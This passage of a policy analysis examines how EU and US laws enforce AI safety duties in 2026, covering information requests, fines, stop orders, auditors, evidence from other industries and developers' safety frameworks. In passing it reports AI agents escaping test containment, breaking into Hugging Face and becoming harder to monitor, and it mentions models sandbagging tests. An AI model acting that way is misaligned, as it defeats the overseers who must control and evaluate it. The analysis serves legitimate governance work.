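The Commission first used these powers three weeks after they began, though sources disagree about the exact date. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while the Mondaq article gives 29 August. The later date can't be right for all the requests, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had already sent them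 to more than 30 companies.

One set of letters concerned safety, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Under Article 91, providers of general-purpose models "shall supply" the information requested, with no exception for simple requests. The letters' title, "Simple request for information", may have led some recipients to think they could decline, as companies can when they receive a simple request about certain AI systems supervised by the AI Office.

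In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents, and on 6 November it sent both companies further questions. Officials asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Officials also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

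The companies could argue that the Act does not apply to models in testing, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted in October. A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during the test but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. This distinction is sensible, but it means the authorities can't intervene until containment has failed. No court has yet ruled on this interpretation.

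Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expect formal proceedings against both companies, possibly not until January 2027. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has therefore used the first of its four powers, but it has not announced an evaluation under Article 92, an order or a fine.

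Information requests can be quite useful, because a company that has to explain its monitoring to a regulator may discover that the monitoring is inadequate. But the regulator still has only the developer's own account, as three civil-society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out in an open letter summarised by Uuk. They want the EU to verify developers' claims about compute and test results, and to be ready to go as far as fining developers and removing their models from the market.

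### What a violation costs

The EU can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). If Alder had €10 billion in annual turnover, its maximum fine would be €300 million. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with less than €500 million in turnover.

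American state laws set penalties as fixed amounts. The table shows how much wrongdoing it would take for Alder to face a €300 million penalty elsewhere. It treats one euro as one dollar.

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | What it would take to reach 300 million |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover | One fine at the maximum |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 300 violations |
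| New York and Illinois | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 101 violations |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | $1 million per violation per day | One violation lasting 300 days |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | One violation lasting 30 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act, defying an emergency order | $20 million per day | 15 days |

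The state figures depend on how courts count violations. If courts counted every misleading statement separately, a company whose chief executive made many of them could owe a large total. But for a single broken promise, Alder would pay California at most $1 million, about 0.01% of its turnover.

Suppose Alder could earn an extra €100 million by releasing a model before finishing its tests. If it considered only fines, the maximum European fine would deter it if the chance of paying exceeded one in three. California's penalty wouldn't deter Alder even if it were certain to pay, because it would still keep 99% of the gain. The state laws must therefore rely mainly on publicity, employees and the lawsuits that may follow a finding.

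The European maximum is also small compared with the harm in question. A fine of €300 million would not compensate anyone for a $1 trillion catastrophe, and Alder couldn't pay a much larger one. For a risk this large, the power to stop a model therefore matters more than punishing its developer afterwards.

### Orders to stop

Several federal bills would give officials a special procedure for suspending a dangerous model. SB 53 and SB 315 have no such procedure and rely on civil penalties.

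Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power is broader than ordering a model's withdrawal from the EU market. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90. The Secretary would need a new finding to renew an order. The government would bear the burden of justifying the order in an administrative hearing. Wilful violations would be crimes.

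Having to stop a model can cost a developer more than a fine. If a quarter of Alder's turnover came from one model, 135 days without it would cost about €925 million in sales, three times the maximum European fine. A loss that large makes the threat effective, but it is also why a careful official would hesitate to carry it out and why the bill limits the power so tightly.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or a shutdown after an incident. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test, with an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the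 event that prompted it. To be sure of covering similar incidents, Congress would have to remove the exclusion for tests and extend the bill to internal models.

A third proposal would require a check before release. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days for its review, with a possible 30 more, and that a developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. By contrast, President Trump's executive order of June 2026 provides only for voluntary reviews and states that it does not authorise licensing.

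The review would cover cyber capabilities and chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but not loss of control. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The deadline protects companies from delays, but it also means that an understaffed agency would approve models by default.

### Auditors who need the next contract

An auditor that depends on a developer's fees may hesitate to fail that developer. The problem would be worse in AI than in ordinary accounting because auditors would have so few clients. If three verifiers shared the roughly five companies in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, each would have one or two clients, and losing one would mean losing half or all of its business.

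The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still depend entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they select. It proposes a clearinghouse to provide accreditation and funding. A government could go further by charging every developer a fee and assigning its evaluator. The evaluator would then have no reason to please the company, though it might want to please the officials who assign the work. Assigning licensed evaluators at random would reduce that problem, and a developer could still object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest.

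Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that a verifier risks its licence if its work proves inadequate, and that without the licence it would lose every client. Fathom adds that competing verifiers can improve their methods without waiting for Congress. But the threat of losing a licence works only if somebody discovers the bad work. With a rare risk such as loss of control, a careless verifier could collect fees for years before anything exposed it. The government would therefore need to repeat some assessments itself, without telling the verifier in advance which ones.

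### Too few people who can do the work

Government testers are also scarce. The Commission unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If a thorough evaluation took six people three months, the whole unit could complete 24 a year, but nobody would be left to read Model Reports or follow up on incidents. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the advocacy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

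Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. He has a point about clearances, but the government, the verifiers and the developers compete for the same experts, and developers can usually pay the most. A regulator with a small staff can do more by hiring outside experts for single evaluations, as the Commission is allowed to do, and by concentrating on the few models that could plausibly escape control. But it would still need enough experts of its own to notice when a contractor's report was wrong.

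### Political pressure

A regulator with enough staff may still be unwilling to act. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could raise tensions further. The White House has also opposed state laws. In February 2026 it wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

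Officials could also use a stop order to pressure a company that has annoyed the government. The FRONTIER Act guards against this fairly well. An order needs written reasons, it expires, Congress receives a copy, and a federal court can review it.

The July bill does less about officials who refuse to act. State attorneys general who opt in could sue for many violations on their own, so a reluctant federal government could not block every penalty. But only the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order, and no other federal body could restrict a model on the same grounds. A verifier could report an imminent catastrophe within 72 hours, and the model could still keep running if the Secretary chose not to act.

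## Does mandatory risk management make an industry safer?

Inspectors, auditors and fines are worth their cost only if mandatory risk management reduces the harm companies cause. There is some evidence from other industries that it does, and the best of it concerns toxic chemicals. The AI laws are too new, and the worst harms too rare, for anyone to know whether these laws work. So far, researchers have mostly measured what developers promise in writing.

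### Toxic chemicals

In the 1990s, 14 US states adopted laws that made manufacturing plants review their production processes and plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. The laws let the plants choose their own goals and methods. Because other states had no such laws, *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) could compare plants that had to plan with plants that didn't. It uses data on just over 31,000 plants, including their reports to a national register of toxic releases.

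The comparison is of how much each plant's releases changed, rather than how much it released. In an invented example, a plant under a planning law cuts its releases from 100,000 pounds a year to 70,000, while a similar plant elsewhere cuts its releases from 100,000 to 85,000. Both may have improved because cleaner equipment became cheaper, so only the first plant's extra cut of 15,000 pounds could be an effect of the law. In the actual data, plants under the laws also had larger falls in total releases, and they were more likely to cut pollution at its source.

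The result is encouraging because the laws were undemanding. But the plants reported their own releases, and *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Industries in states that passed planning laws may also have already been cleaning up faster. And the study measured routine pollution, while the AI laws are mainly about disasters.

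### Chicken and oil platforms

The evidence from food is more mixed. Before the 1996 rules on hazard planning, the US Department of Agriculture found *Salmonella* on about 20% of broiler chickens. Its inspectors' tests found it on about 11.5% in 2002 but about 16% in 2005, although every plant still had its plan. The department didn't pick plants at random for these tests, so part of the change may reflect which plants it visited. The 1996 rules also set limits on *Salmonella*, so it is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the early improvement came from planning.

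Britain's offshore oil industry is a closer comparison for AI, because its rules are meant to prevent rare disasters. In July 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. After a public inquiry, Britain began requiring the operator of each offshore installation to write a safety case and have the regulator accept it before running the installation. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice requires such approval.

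In the 30 years after the rules took effect in 1993, no accident on a British platform came close to Piper Alpha's death toll. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If such disasters happen at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is

e^(−*rt*)

The British offshore industry had operated for roughly 20 years before the Piper Alpha disaster. If the true rate was one such disaster every 20 years and the safety cases had no effect, the chance of going 30 years without one would still be about 22%.

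Officials therefore look at smaller events, such as gas leaks, and at the condition of the equipment. Between 2004 and 2007 Britain's Health and Safety Executive inspected nearly 100 offshore installations and found widespread weaknesses in how companies maintained safety-critical equipment, even though every installation needed an accepted safety case to operate. The safety cases may still have prevented accidents, but they didn't guarantee good maintenance.

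### Why these results may not carry over to AI

Bennear had 31,000 plants to study, but SB 53 applies to only about five to eight companies, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. If a law covered four of eight developers and had no effect, those four would still turn out to be the safest four by chance once in 70 times, because there are 70 ways to pick four companies out of eight. In practice, the large developers came under SB 53 on the same day, so there is hardly anyone left to compare them with.

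AI also changes faster than chemical production. A plant may run the same process for ten years, so a fall in its chemical releases probably means that someone acted to reduce them. A developer replaces its best model several times a year. If incidents doubled after a law took effect, the law might have failed, or the new models might be able to do more.

The worst AI accidents have not happened, so nobody can measure whether mandatory risk management makes them rarer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) adds that other industries improved by learning from accidents, but that AI developers may not be able to do so if the first serious accident is irreversible. It also mentions sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests, a difficulty that chemical plants don't present.

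Regulators can still learn from older industries by tracking unsanctioned actions by AI agents, as British officials track gas leaks. But gas leaks are known to lead to explosions, while nobody has shown how often a minor unsanctioned action by an AI agent leads to a major one.

### How developers' plans score

Stelling and colleagues, writing for SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria. Most of the criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so the scores do not measure compliance with the EU's Code, though the criteria overlap with it. Each framework gets a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 0% if it doesn't mention the criterion. A firm commitment scores higher than a promise to "consider" something. One researcher initially scored three of the four areas and a second scored the other, governance. Two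 more then checked all 780 scores.

Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. They calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Best company | Copying the best practice on each criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
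| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

A score of 18% does not mean that a company has dealt with 18% of its risks, because the criteria are deliberately ambitious and a company gets credit for having a procedure regardless of its quality. A developer could score well for having a threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model. The scores also cover only published frameworks, so a careful company that publishes little would do badly.

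The ranking depends heavily on what the scorers count. SaferAI scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework contains firmer commitments. AI Lab Watch, which also considered other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates that it ranked third with 24%.

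The median score for measures to reduce the risk of loss of control was 6%, which is harder to explain away. Developers who offered anything here usually described research they hoped to do. This may be an honest account of the state of the science, but it is of little help to an official who has to decide whether a model is safe to use.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Unlike SaferAI's study, the index considers test results, company conduct and survey answers. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The index's grades for safety frameworks alone range from B- to F. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and several of its reviewers are well-known critics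 of the industry, so the letter grades are less informative than the specific gaps the index describes.

### Did anything change after the laws took effect?

These scores show how companies differ from one another. Researchers would have to compare the same companies before and after a law to find out whether it changed anything.

The laws seem to have led companies to produce more documents. The index's reviewers, who saw evidence up to 3 June 2026, observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But they thought the new versions had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. All of these companies except xAI had also weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause.

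*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of SB 53. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of company frameworks and checked whether each company's own account of the revision explained what had changed. For 64% of the important changes, the account did not describe the change precisely enough for a reader to learn which commitment had changed and in which direction. Google DeepMind, for example, removed a threshold of doubling the speed of AI research and kept only "substantially accelerating", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

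SB 53 has required large developers to justify such changes since January 2026. Companies failed to properly identify 60% of changes before that date and 67% after it. Only three revisions fall before the date and five after, so the rise could easily be chance. The data show no improvement, but the law lets a company justify a new framework in general terms without listing each commitment it altered. Zhu proposes that the law require such a list.

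He also found that 75% of the existing commitments that changed became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. This figure overstates the decline because it leaves out 173 commitments that companies added. With those included, slightly less than half of the changes were for the worse. Some commitments that moved may even have gained legal force. Anthropic moved its promises about security audits into a separate compliance framework, part of which closely follows the wording of SB 53. But readers cannot check how that framework has developed, because Anthropic withdrew its first three versions.

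Zhu's study needs independent confirmation. Language models did most of the coding, and no other person coded the changes independently. The models' codes also differed fairly often on whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change.

Comparisons between countries offer some evidence that law can matter, but the evidence is mixed. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited Chinese rules on content labels and incident reports with giving Chinese companies stronger basic accountability on some indicators than their Western competitors. But in the 2026 index the French company Mistral finished last, although the EU has the most detailed law. This may be partly because the index relies largely on public evidence, while the Code lets a company send its framework to the AI Office without publishing it. The reviewers also stopped collecting evidence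 two months before the Commission could impose fines.

### What experts expected in 2024

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts before any of these laws applied to developers. It asked which of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. The ranges in the table show the lowest and highest agreement across these four risks.

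| Measure | Experts who thought it would work | Position in the EU and California |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents, near misses and security threats | 70–91% | Some incidents, but not near misses alone |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | Required by the Code; large Californian developers must publish a summary of theirs |
| Outside audit of the model before release | 62–87% | Required by the Code, with exceptions |
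| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% | California protects certain safety staff |
| Limits set by a third party that trigger a halt | 51–78% | Not required |

Legislators have therefore adopted weaker versions of several measures that the experts favoured. The survey can't show that the stronger versions would work, because it recorded opinions. Uuk and colleagues also asked the experts to assume that the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well and competent officials would supervise it, all of which are in doubt. Only about six of the 76 experts worked in industry. Loss of control was not one of the four risks the survey covered, so it is of limited help with the hardest part of these laws.

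### Paperwork without safety

Critics fear that companies will write impressive documents and carry on as before. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the statute, SB 53, against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague agreement. It argues that the law secures "disclosure of intent" when the public needs verified compliance.

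In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, completed the year before, had missed the danger. The official review blamed this partly on a widespread assumption among those involved that the aircraft was safe anyway. They had treated the safety case as a document to finish instead of using it to test that assumption.

Aviation software seems to be a counterexample, but its safety record depends on what counts as a failure. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, repeat a claim that no airliner has crashed because software developed and certified under the industry's DO-178 standard failed. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, the flight-control software did what its designers had specified, but the specification was dangerous. An AI developer could likewise follow its framework exactly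 and still lose control of a model in a way the framework did not cover.

The best reply is that outsiders would have even less to check without the documents. In 2025 xAI released its Grok 4 model without a report on its tests, although it had promised in its framework to share the results. Outsiders noticed because the promise was in writing. California can now seek a penalty when a large developer breaks such a promise. Bennear's study also suggests that some managers act on what they find when a law makes them look. The objection is therefore a good argument for spending more on inspection and against relying on plans alone. It would justify dropping the plans only if the plans made companies or officials complacent, as seems to have happened with the Nimrod.

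### What the duties cost

The best-known estimates of the AI Act's costs date from 2021 and concern high-risk systems, not general-purpose models. The European Commission's impact assessment put the cost of meeting the requirements at about €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sceptical of the law, estimated that it would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's supporting study objected that the Center had assumed companies did not already follow any of the required practices. Both estimates are of little use for predicting the costs to a developer with a billion-euro training budget.

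Suppose, as a rough estimate, that compliance takes 50 specialists who each cost €400,000 a year, or €20 million in total. That is 0.2% of annual turnover for Alder, the invented company that takes in €10 billion, but 4% for a company that takes in €500 million. Eight companies would together spend €160 million a year. If a catastrophe would cost €1 trillion, the duties would break even by reducing its annual probability by about 0.016 percentage points.

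Nobody can show that the laws achieve this reduction, but it is a small one, and companies probably worry less about the wages than about delay, which is more expensive. If a month of extra testing costs Alder a twelfth of its annual sales, it loses more than €800 million, or 40 times its yearly bill for specialists. That is an extreme case, because the old model would still bring in money. But it explains why companies that can easily afford the paperwork may still resist a rule that can delay a release. Delay also hurts customers, who have to wait for a useful product, so a regulator should demand it only when the extra tests could change the decision about the release.

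### Leaving the strict market

A developer that dislikes a law can withhold its models where the law applies. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold a model that handled images as well as text from the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. That dispute was mainly about training on Europeans' personal data, so it shows that a large company will sometimes withhold a model because of regulation, but not that it would do so because of risk management requirements.

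So far companies have mostly tried to change or delay the rules instead. According to AI Frontiers, 46 chief executives asked the EU to pause the duties for general-purpose models for two years. The duties began on time, and most of the leading Western developers signed the Code. In the United States, OpenAI and Meta mildly supported SB 53 but warned that different rules in every state could slow innovation, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

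Leaving a large market is expensive. If Alder earned a fifth of its turnover in the EU, it would give up €2 billion a year to save €20 million. A small developer with few European customers might still leave, but large developers are more likely to release their models in Europe a few months late. This delay disadvantages European users but leaves the developer under the Act.

The objection is stronger for loss of control, because a model that escapes in California can do damage in Europe even if nobody sells it there. If a developer stayed out of the EU market because of a strict law, the EU would lose its right to see the test results and would still face much of the danger. This is a reason for several countries to pass similar laws, and for the law in the country where a developer trains its models to cover internal use. Papadatos suggests that a global company may find it easier to use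 one set of procedures everywhere, in which case the rules of the strictest large market would improve safety elsewhere too.

### Rules written too early

The last objection is that nobody yet knows what good practice looks like, so the law may make companies keep using the methods of 2025 for years. California's governor made a similar argument in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the senator who later wrote SB 53. In his veto message, quoted in a bill analysis by the California State Assembly, he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe but said that regulation "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". He then asked a group of experts for a report, and SB 53 followed the next year.

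CSIS finds that the American states have passed modest laws that mirror what the industry already does, while the most demanding bills failed. This supports the worry that the law will lock in current practice. But developers have continued to rewrite their frameworks since SB 53 took effect, and Zhu's figures suggest that they still have too much freedom to change their commitments.

The SaferAI scores may help legislators decide which practices the law can safely prescribe now. In governance, a company that copied its competitors' best practices would score 75%, against a median of 20%. Risk officers, board committees and internal audits have a long history in banking and aviation, so most developers could adopt them without waiting for new research. A legislator could require them today with little risk of entrenching a bad method. In analysing and evaluating risk, a company that copied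 the best practices would score only 39%, which suggests that better methods have yet to be invented. A law that prescribed one company's current test for loss of control could do harm, because developers would have less reason to look for a better one. It would be wiser to require developers to publish their methods and let outsiders look for flaws in them, and to require an official to revise the minimum requirements every year.
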